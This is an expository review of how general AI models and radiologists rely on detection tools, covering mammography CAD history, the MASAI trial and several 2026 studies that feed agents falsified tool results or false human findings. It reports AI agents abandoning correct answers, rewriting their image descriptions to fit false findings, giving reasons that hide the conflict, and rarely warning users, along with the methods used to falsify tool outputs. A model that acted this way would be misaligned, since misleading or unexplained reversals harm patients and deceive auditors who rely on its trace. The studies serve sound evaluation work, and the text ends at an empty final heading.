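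The detectors' results on Open-I and VinDr, two collections of X-rays that differ from the ones they were trained on, show why such a selector is needed. The detector with the highest accuracy on both (84.1% and 75.7%) had the lowest F1 scores (6.6% and 4.7%) because it missed most of the disease. The table compares ToolSelect with the best single model, a random choice, and a perfect selector that always picks the model that will do best.

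| Task and measure | Random choice | Best single model | ToolSelect | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, Open-I (macro-F1) | 9.5% | 13.4% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| Disease detection, VinDr (macro-F1) | 20.8% | 24.8% | 59.9% | 66.2% |
| Report writing (agreement on clinical content) | 11.7% | 16.3% | 24.2% | 27.7% |
| Locating a finding (overlap with the expert's box) | 32.4% | 40.7% | 50.1% | 56.2% |
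| Multiple-choice questions (accuracy) | 46.5% | 63.2% | 72.0% | 96.5% |

ToolSelect beat the best single model on every task. Ten other selection methods did less well, and several fell below the best single model.

The last column exaggerates how much the models complement each other. Thirteen models answered the multiple-choice questions. If each question had four options and they all guessed at random, at least one would be right 97.6% of the time (1 − 0.75¹³). A perfect selector could therefore reach 96.5% even if no model had any special skill.

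The large gains in disease detection may not come mainly from choosing the right tool. The selector in Saha and colleagues' system takes both the X-ray and each detector's answer as inputs, and it learned from the same two collections that supplied the test cases. It may have learned to recognise the diseases and then picked whichever detector agreed with it. In that case, much of the accuracy would come from the selector, which nobody has validated as a detector. Training an ordinary classifier on the same cases, without the 17 detectors, would show how much the choice of tool contributes. A hospital would also have to run all 17 detectors before choosing one, because the selector needs their answers, so selection would not save computing time by running fewer tools, as Saha and colleagues suggest it could.

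## Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to 2026

Medical agents are recent and most exist only as experiments, but radiologists have used a narrow tool to help read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) since 1998. The tool, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots, and the radiologist decides what to do about them, as a general model does when a detector returns a result. No other pairing of a tested tool with a general reasoner has as long a record.

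### How the early software marked a film

The first approved system was the ImageChecker M1000 from R2 Technology, a Californian company. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes how it worked. A technician fed each film into a laser scanner, which digitised it. One part of the program looked for spots above a set brightness, which can be microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits). If three or more lay within an area about 2.5 mm wide, the program drew a triangle there. The other part looked for masses by tracing how brightness changed at their edges, and for bright spokes radiating from a centre, a sign that cancer is more likely. A neural network weighed these features, and if the total passed a threshold, the program placed an asterisk.

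According to FDA (1998), radiologists were supposed to read the films first, and only then switch on the software's marks and check whether they had missed any marked area. If radiologists keep to this order, and never drop a suspicion because the software left it unmarked, the marks can help them find more cancers without making them miss any they would have found alone, and the worst outcome would be some extra false alarms.

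### The case for approval

The agency stated that ImageChecker helped radiologists detect almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80. It based this on the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. An advisory panel had unanimously endorsed the device (The Gray Sheet, *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*).

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) estimated the software's potential benefit. The researchers collected 427 earlier mammograms from women in whom a later screening found cancer. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of these mammograms had warranted recalling the woman for more tests. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115.

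According to the study, the original radiologists had found 427 of 542 cancers, or 79%. If they had also acted on all of the software's 89 correct marks, they would have found 95%. But the study did not test whether they would have done so, and it concluded only that the software "could have potentially helped". Among 14 radiologists the study followed, the recall rate was 8.3% before they got the software and 7.6% after, so the marks did not appear to cause more false alarms.

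Few clinics bought the software at first. In 2002 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began to pay extra for its use. It paid $17.14 per use in the first year and $19.13 in the second, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Among Medicare patients, the share of screening mammograms read with the software rose from 3.5% in 2001 to 79.7% in 2009, according to The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*. Clinics adopted the software while evidence from ordinary practice was still sparse.

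### What happened in ordinary practice

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three US states. Seven of the facilities had adopted the software. Imaging Technology News (2007) gives the main results. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, which means about 30 more needless recalls per 1,000 women without breast cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7%. The number of women recalled for every cancer found rose from about 24 to about 31.

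Overall accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was also lower with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919). This area is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) notes that the change in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

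In the accompanying editorial, Ferris Hall called the study the most comprehensive so far but objected that it did not allow for the time radiologists need to get used to the software. The seven facilities had used it for only seven months on average. A radiologist who is new to the marks may act on many that an experienced user would dismiss.

Defenders of computer-aided detection soon had favourable results. Matthew Gromet's group at a radiology practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, compared three ways of reading nearly 250,000 mammograms. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008), one reader with the software was more sensitive than two readers without it and recalled fewer women, though more than one reader without it.

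A randomised trial in England followed in the same year. European screening programmes usually have two people read each mammogram, and the trial tested whether software could replace the second reader. Most of the women had their films read both ways. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports that two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with the software found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and the software, a difference that *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography* describes as significant.

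The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. Of the 227 cancers found by either method, 29 were found only by the two readers and 28 only by the single reader with software. Some of this difference is chance, since the same reader may judge a film differently on another day. The trial supports replacing a second reader with software, but it had no group in which one person read without software, so it can't show how many of the 198 cancers the software helped to find. That was the main question in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

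Later American studies were less favourable. In 2011, Fenton's group analysed 1.6 million mammograms from seven states. Yee (2011) reports in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that specificity was again lower with the software and that sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* adds that invasive cancers were no smaller or less advanced with the software.

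The most thorough comparison came in 2015 from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of US mammography registries. It covered 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009 and read by 271 radiologists.

| Measure | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
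| Invasive cancers found | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Ductal carcinoma in situ is an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. It often shows up as microcalcifications, which the triangles marked.

These results address two of the defenders' objections. All the images were digital, so old film equipment was not to blame. The researchers also repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year of using the software, and the results did not change. Hall may still have been partly right about 2007, since the loss of specificity had disappeared by the time of this study, probably because radiologists had learned to dismiss the false marks. But they still did not find more cancers with the software than without it.

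Another objection is that sensitivity, as such studies measure it, can understate how many more cancers are found with software. They define it as the cancers found at screening divided by all those diagnosed within a year. Suppose that radiologists without software find 80 cancers and another 20 come to light within the year, so sensitivity is 80%. If software adds five cancers that would otherwise have surfaced two years later, sensitivity becomes 85 of 105, or only 81%, even though 6% more cancers were found. The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain the result here, because the number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations was also the same with and without the software.

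One result from 2015 suggests harm. Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes read with the software and sometimes without, the odds of finding a cancer were 47% lower with it. At that ratio, a radiologist who found 87% of cancers unaided would find about 78% with the software. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 3% to 71%. These radiologists also read relatively few mammograms without the software, and those mammograms were not chosen at random. If the effect is real, some of the radiologists did not work the way the agency described in 1998. Either they dismissed areas they had found suspicious when the software did not mark them, or they read less carefully at first because a check would follow.

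### Nearly every mark is false

The low rate of cancer among screened women explains much of the disappointment. About five in every 1,000 have cancer. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which an early version of the software placed an average of 2.8 marks per woman. At that rate, 1,000 women would receive about 2,800 marks. If the software marks four of the five cancers, each in two views of the breast, eight marks are correct and the other 2,792, or 99.7%, are false.

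Most of the correct marks don't help either, because a radiologist who finds four of the five cancers unaided needs help only with the fifth. If the software marks 77% of missed cancers, as it did in Burhenne's study, it marks one missed cancer for about every 1,300 women, among some 3,600 marks in total.

The radiologist has to dismiss almost all of these marks. If one false mark in 100 leads to a recall, there will be up to 28 needless recalls per 1,000 women, close to the increase of 30 that Fenton's study implies. If the radiologist accepts only one in 1,000, needless recalls fall to about three. But a radiologist who dismisses marks that readily is likely to dismiss the useful one too, resulting in a missed correction.

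Tests in which many of the women have cancer make this trade look better than it is. In the test with 2.8 marks per woman, 31 of the 120 women had cancers that screening had missed. Nineteen radiologists read the films with and without the software. With it, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases instead of 16.9%. Many people would accept this trade when a quarter of the women have cancer. Among 1,000 women of whom five have cancer, the same changes would mean at most 0.5 more cancers detected and about 70 more needless recalls.

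### Weaker and stronger readers

An average can also hide opposite effects on different readers. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a British experiment in which 50 people each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. Each person read the set twice, once with the ImageChecker and once without. The original analysis had found no significant effect of the software.

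In the new analysis, the team measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's ability, also without the software, as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect reading. They then used regression to estimate how the software changed the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty.

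With the software, the 44 less able readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the six most able readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points. The table shows how the readers and the software each performed alone.

| Reader | Easier cancers found | Harder cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less able readers, unaided | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| 6 most able readers, unaided | 92.2% | 40.4% |
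| Software alone | 82.2% | 26.7% |

The software missed the same cancers as the readers, correctly marking only four of the 15 harder ones, so it helped least where readers most needed it. Missing marks may have made the best readers less accurate. A reader who half suspects a cancer has a reason to dismiss it if the software leaves it unmarked, and the best readers had more of these suspicions.

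Luck could also account for much of the best readers' loss. The team identified these readers from their unaided results on the same films, and some of those results were probably lucky. Luck tends not to repeat, so their 40.4% would have drifted towards the other readers' 29.3% on a second reading even without software; the measured loss took them to about 26%. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explanation because ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the p-value was 0.08 with only 50 readers. They also chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results.

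Other experiments had mixed results. The same researchers had earlier tested radiologists on sets with many cancers that the software failed to mark, and the radiologists were significantly less sensitive with it. But in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% for seven breast specialists and from 75.4% to 78.0% for 13 trainees. That study shows that specialists don't always lose sensitivity when they use the software, but it doesn't directly test the same claim because it grouped readers by training, not by measured ability.

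### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, measured it by giving 27 radiologists suggestions described as coming from an AI system. The radiologists had to assign each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was right in all of the first ten cases and wrong in 12 of the next 40.

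| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. The system's first ten suggestions were correct, which may have led the radiologists to trust it, as they would come to trust a good product.

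The override rate, the share of correct judgements that a false result replaces, cannot be calculated from these figures because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare the results with reading without AI. Some of the 12 cases may have been hard enough that radiologists would have got them wrong anyway. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

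A smaller experiment from July 2026 did include unaided reading. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers assess 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the 14 cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The readers had already seen these cases, which should have helped them if it had any effect. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases, so the readers appear to have searched less thoroughly.

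False marks had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the tool. The tool displayed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that already worried them. In one healthy case with scores of 10% and 35%, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the tool, and two did with it.

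The harm in this experiment came from omission errors. Chen's team advises makers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, since cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. These aims conflict for a given tool, so a maker needs a more accurate tool to achieve both.

### The MASAI trial

Newer detectors use deep learning, in which a network learns from examples what cancer looks like. The strongest evidence on them comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one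 radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also highlighted suspicious spots for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds the counts.

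| Result | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1, so roughly one examination in eight got a second reader. Radiologists still found more cancers and recalled about as many healthy women. The early software never achieved this combination in American practice.

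The software's effect on interval cancers is less certain than the 12% reduction ecancer reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which is compatible with a large fall or a modest rise. The researchers had aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did so.

The higher sensitivity may also overstate the software's benefit. Two randomised groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the software group and 355 in the control group. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 65 extra diagnoses may be due to chance, and the rest are cancers that would have surfaced later or never. If none of the 65 would have surfaced within two years, screening with the software found 273 of the 355 cancers that would have,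 or 77%, compared with 74% in the control group.

Screening is meant to find cancers early, but it can also find cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which leads to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers were worth finding early, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round will provide a better test, because if the software found dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up among the same women.

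### A better tool in a different place

MASAI changed both the tool and the workflow, so it can't show how much each contributed. The tool is clearly better than the early software. In the test described above, the early software marked the mammograms of 73 of 89 healthy women, so a mark gave the radiologist very little information. In MASAI, a score of 10 was rare enough to be worth the radiologist's attention.

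A score of 10 also sent an examination to a second reader, whether or not the first reader trusted the score. The early software, by contrast, could help only if a radiologist looked at a mark and changed a decision. But MASAI also used marks, so automation bias could still occur. If the program gave a cancer a low score, the woman lost her second reader, and the absence of a mark might have reassured the first.

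Other workflows hide the tool's result from radiologists until they have formed their own opinions. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* found this better than ordinary double reading. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a small experiment suggesting that even the older kind of software might have done more good if used this way.

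Improving the tool further may not be enough. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. The update therefore mainly improved results on cancers that radiologists were already finding. Several competing programs also reach an area under the ROC curve of about 0.92 or 0.93, and the researchers suggest that accuracy may have plateaued. They think the remaining problem is how best to combine the software with radiologists.

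Some researchers now propose to leave radiologists out of many readings. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. If only examinations with high scores from the software went to radiologists, human reading would fall by about 70%, and screening would miss 2.7% of the cancers it now finds. Using one reader instead of two for every examination would save only half the work, so a 70% reduction means that many examinations would have no human reader. The software could not mislead radiologists in those cases, but they could not correct its errors either. Because the study was retrospective, it could not show how radiologists would read if they received only examinations flagged as high-risk. A French study covered in the same commentary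 uses the software last, to recheck mammograms that radiologists have classified as normal or benign.

### The radiologist as a stand-in for a general model

The tests before 1998 showed that the software could mark most of the cancers that radiologists had missed. They could not show how radiologists would respond after months of dismissing false marks, or whether radiologists would search less carefully when they had the software. Povyakalo and colleagues warn that a tool's sensitivity and specificity may be poor predictors of its effect on clinicians' decisions. US rules now take account of this. The regulation, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires the maker of such software to show that it improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed.

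That evidence applies to clinicians, not to a general model that receives the same marks. Given the mammography record, it is reasonable to expect omission errors, commission errors and missed corrections from a general model too. The record doesn't show how often they will occur, because radiologists and general models differ in several important ways.

A radiologist can check the tool's output by looking at the image again. In the 2015 study, radiologists found 87.3% of cancers without the software, so they had good judgement of their own to weigh against the tool's. RadAgent's orchestrator processes only text, so it has no independent reading of the image that a tool's result could displace, and it depends on its other tools to catch whatever one of them misses.

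Radiologists also differ from one another, so their gains and losses from computer-aided detection may partly cancel out across a country. If a hospital group uses one general model for every examination, and that model treats the absence of a mark as proof of health, the same error will occur at every site.

A general model is much easier to test than a radiologist, however. Dratsch's team had to recruit 27 radiologists, and a radiologist who has read a mammogram may remember it the next time. A tester can give a general model the same case with a true result, a false one and none, each time with no memory of earlier runs. Testers can therefore measure the override rate before any patient is involved. Researchers have since run this kind of test on AI agents.

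## What agents do when a tool returns a false result

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested whether an AI agent gives up a correct reading of a medical image when a tool or a person contradicts it. In August 2026, they ran the test on four of Anthropic's Claude models, listed here from lowest to highest in the company's range: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They used 20 yes-or-no questions from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD.

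Each case had two phases. In the first, the agent received only the image and the question, and submitted an answer, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. In the second, the team kept that answer on record and introduced a finding that was the opposite of the truth. In one version, the agent could call an image-analysis tool, which returned the finding as structured data. In the other, the finding appeared in the conversation as a quotation from a radiologist. The agent then answered again, without having been warned that a finding might be false.

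The table covers only the cases that the agent got right in the first phase, so every error in it is a commission error.

| Model | Correct at first | Gave up the answer after the tool's finding | Gave up the answer after the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) |

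The false tool result misled the stronger models much less often than the weaker ones, while the quotation misled all four at similar rates. Roy and colleagues had expected no difference, because clinicians in an earlier experiment had followed wrong advice equally often whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. An agent in a hospital would read old reports and referral notes as well as tool results, so a safety test that falsified only the tool results could make Opus 5 look far more resistant to false information than it is.

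The design can't show that the word "radiologist" caused the difference, because the two findings also reached the agent in different ways. The agent received the radiologist's finding as a prose quotation it hadn't requested, but it got the tool's finding by calling the tool, which returned data labeled with the tool's name. To separate these effects, the team would need to test two more versions, one with a machine's finding in prose and one with a radiologist's finding returned by a tool.

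Some of the tool's false findings also never reached the agent. Sonnet 5 called the tool in eight of its 15 cases, and the seven cases without a call counted as resistance. It gave up its answer in three of the eight cases with a call, or 37.5%. Counting only cases with a call changes the other models' rates by five points or less. The team had planned for 251 cases but stopped at 20, so a single case moves a rate by six to eight points. The order of the models is more reliable than any of the percentages.

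Better image reading doesn't explain that order, because Haiku 4.5 answered 90.0% of the questions correctly from the image alone and Opus 5 only 72.2%. When the tool returned a false result, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell to 15% and Opus 5's to about 67%. The 15% and 67% are rough estimates of c in the formula for the combination, the chance that the general model corrects a wrong result. A model can have a high c because it judges the tool's results well or because it ignores them. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it probably ignored some true findings too.

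### Fourteen models and three tools

Twenty questions are too few for reliable rates. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, a study from September, tested 14 models on hundreds of tasks, though none involved medical images. The team altered the results of three tools:

- Web search, for 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, often one that had once been true, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor.
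- A sub-agent, a second language model that summarised documents for the first. The team replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- A code executor, for 300 arithmetic problems. A program multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contained the false content when a tool had returned it. The override rate is the same measure, limited to questions that the model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

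| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a false result is not always a fault, since a model searches the web because it may not know the answer, and it often has no reason to doubt a plausible one. The override rate is a better measure of harm. Without search, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to the monkey Albert II after seeing the altered results. Both rates describe what happens once a tool is wrong. If search returned a false answer one time in ten, a model with an override rate of 56.4% would get wrong about 6% of the questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

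Override rates differed widely between models. Muse Glimmer-30B and GPT-5.4-nano each solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but with the code executor, Muse Glimmer-30B had an override rate of 4.7% and GPT-5.4-nano had a rate of 60.2%. Being able to find the right answer did not ensure that a model would reject a false one. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, had override rates of 33.3–40.0% on a subset of 90 search questions.

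Models were more likely to adopt plausible errors. They adopted 56.3% of the false numbers that had the right sign and 14.7% of those that had the wrong one. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. This is discouraging for perception tools, because a good detector's false marks are usually plausible, as when it marks a blood vessel that looks like a nodule.

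Agents also deferred more when they had no access to the source. Seven models answered four-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had received. They adopted the false claim in its report 94.7% of the time, with an override rate of 91.9%. Their deference was reasonable, since they averaged only 40.3% accuracy without the report and many of the correct answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses. But RadAgent's text-only orchestrator also can't see the CT scan it is working on, so it too has to rely on its tools' reports.

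Six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. Some of this gap may come from the agent following its instructions, which told it to solve the problem with the code executor. For search and the sub-agent, the source made little difference. The effect of the source ran in the opposite direction in the radiology audit, so the two studies together don't support a general rule that models trust people more than tools.

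### Two false results in one task

Most real tasks need more than one tool. Yang and colleagues wrote 54 problems in which the agent had to find a literary fact, use it to look up a number in a table, and then do a calculation. Six models used the code executor and either web search or the sub-agent.

| Tools | Accuracy, both results correct | Accuracy, both results false |
|---|---|---|
| Search and code executor | 98.4% | 19.8% |
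| Sub-agent and code executor | 98.8% | 26.2% |

These losses are about what two independent errors would produce. With search, the models adopted 62.6% of the false facts and 52.7% of the false calculations. If these errors were independent, the models would avoid both in 0.374 × 0.473 = 18% of problems, close to the 19.8% they solved. The comparison is rough because the models did not always call both tools, but there is little sign that an agent that rejected one false result was much more likely to reject the other.

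### What the trace records

In one case from the radiology audit, Opus 5 first wrote, correctly, that both halves of the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs, had "a normal upward dome/convex contour", with no flattening to suggest overinflated lungs. After the false quotation, it described overinflated lungs and a "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour", and added that this matched the radiologist's reading. Opus 5 had changed its description of the same image to fit the false finding.

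Such rewriting was common. Roy and colleagues had a language model label the reasons given for every commission error, in 11 groups defined by model and condition. In ten groups, none of the reasons mentioned a conflict with the finding, and in the other group two of 13 did. In each group, between two-thirds and all of the reasons cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. After the false tool result, 40% of Haiku 4.5's reasons didn't mention the tool. No person checked these labels, but the diaphragm case shows the rewriting without them.

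This weakens the claim that a trace lets a person find errors. The log would still contain the false finding, but it would also contain a detailed description of the image that agrees with it, and the two would look like independent observations. An auditor could tell that the second description followed the finding only from the answer in the first phase, and an ordinary agent doesn't record an answer before it calls its tools. A developer could require one, then use a few lines of code to flag every case in which a tool result changed the answer, whatever reasons the agent gave. Some flagged changes would be proper corrections, so a person would still have to look at the scan.

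Longer records of reasoning can be more informative, and Yang and colleagues had the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models adopted a false number on an arithmetic problem, a mention of a conflict appeared in the reasoning in 87.9% of cases for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger. The correct number appeared in 73.0% and 64.2% of cases, respectively. Yet none of the smaller model's 355 wrong answers included a warning to the user, and only 12 of the larger model's 173 did. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned users far more often than the other models, the figure was 1.5%.

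An auditor with the Qwen models' full reasoning could therefore have found many of these errors. But some companies release only summaries of a model's reasoning. In the summaries from two GPT models, mentions of a conflict appeared in only 4–15% of such cases. A hospital that relies on the trace should find out whether it will get the full reasoning or a summary.

### Mistakes that perception tools make on their own

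Both studies used false results that researchers had invented, whereas *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the natural mistakes of working perception tools. Its agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B, answered multiple-choice questions about everyday images using six tools, for reading text, detecting objects, detecting small objects, outlining, cropping and estimating depth. The researchers had the model choose an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls. The calls turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The rest did not immediately change whether the answer was right, so the net gain was about two right answers per 100 calls.

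The team had a vision-language model judge a sample of 1,000 calls to find out how often faulty output was the cause. In 309 calls, the tool was wrong and the agent's answer had been right. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these calls (13.9%). This figure is rough because two rounds of automatic judging disagreed on 35% of the sample.

This rate is well below most of the rates in the experiments with invented errors, probably because many natural mistakes have no bearing on the question. A misplaced box around a car does no harm if the question is about a road sign. The effect was much larger when Liu and colleagues inserted a message that directly contradicted the image. They asked the model whether an object was visible in photographs that contained it. The model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.993 after a message that the detector had found the object, but only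 0.142 after a message that it had found nothing. This is how an omission error arises. The model could process the whole photograph, but the missing detection affected its answer more than what the photograph showed.

False marks that occur naturally can also mislead a medical agent. *Meissa* (2026), a paper on one such agent, describes a case in which a tool falsely marked an area in an image. The model took the size of the marked area as evidence that the mark was right, reasoning that the area was "significant, confirming its presence", and changed a correct visual judgement to a wrong answer.

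### Do stronger models resist better?

The radiology audit suggests that a hospital could reduce the problem by buying a stronger model. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, June 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Its agents sorted scientific papers into 40 subject categories with the help of a tool, a graph neural network that classified each paper partly by the citations linking it to others. The agent's answer matched the tool's in 60% of cases when the agent ran on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion, and 98% with 7 billion.

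The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Radiology audit | Graph-network study |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Four recent Claude models | Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Accuracy without the tool | 72–90% | 16–42% for the largest model, depending on the papers |
| Accuracy of the tool | 0%, by design | 30–71%, depending on the papers |
| Answer recorded before the tool call | Yes | No |
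| Instructions | Free to skip the tool | Told to gather evidence with tools first |
| What the rate counts | Correct answers given up | All answers that match the tool's, right or wrong |

The last row explains much of the conflict. Agreeing with a tool is harmful only when the tool is wrong and the agent could have done better. In every group of papers, the graph network was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model on its own, so copying it was usually sensible. Two other models of about that size, Mistral and OLMo, followed the tool in only 53% and 60% of cases and did worse as a result. They were right 32% and 36% of the time, compared with 49% for the tool they had overruled.

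The agent that copied the graph network could request an anomaly score, described to it as a sign that the network was probably wrong. In 83% of cases it made one call, took the predicted category and never requested the score. This is better evidence of poor judgement than the comparison Wang and Vemuri use to argue that the agent passed up better options. For papers whose neighbours mostly belong to the same category, a separate agent that looked up the neighbours' categories was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the graph network, but the copying agent had no such lookup.

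"Stronger" also means different things in the two studies. An even smaller Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could hardly call the tool, and nearly all the rise in agreement came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At that scale, a stronger model may mainly be better at following the instructions for using a tool, which all four Claude models could already do well.

Other results are mixed. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave two of the same Claude models 31 mathematics problems and falsified one tool result in each problem. Both models had scored 100% with correct results. Haiku 4.5 fell to 72.4% and Sonnet 5 to 81.5%. This is the same order as in the audit, but Haiku gave only eight wrong answers and Sonnet five. In the arithmetic tests of Yang and colleagues, the larger of two Qwen3 models had a lower override rate than the smaller (34.0% against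 52.2%), but the larger of two open GPT models had a slightly higher one (59.2% against 55.5%).

The most plausible reading is that being a stronger model helps in rejecting a false result when the model can check it, as with a simple sum, but helps much less when the tool is the best evidence available. This doesn't explain how the models ranked in the audit, where Opus 5 was the worst at reading the images but the best at resisting the tool's false results. Its training may have made it discount such tools, but nobody has tested this.

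Stronger models had little protection against false statements from people. In the audit, the quotation misled Opus 5 in ten of 13 cases. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, when they falsely accused coding agents of mistakes in finished, correct work. Across 14 recent models, the agents damaged the work in up to 60.06% of runs. The stronger ones often did so after recovering the evidence that supported the work.

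### Instructions to check

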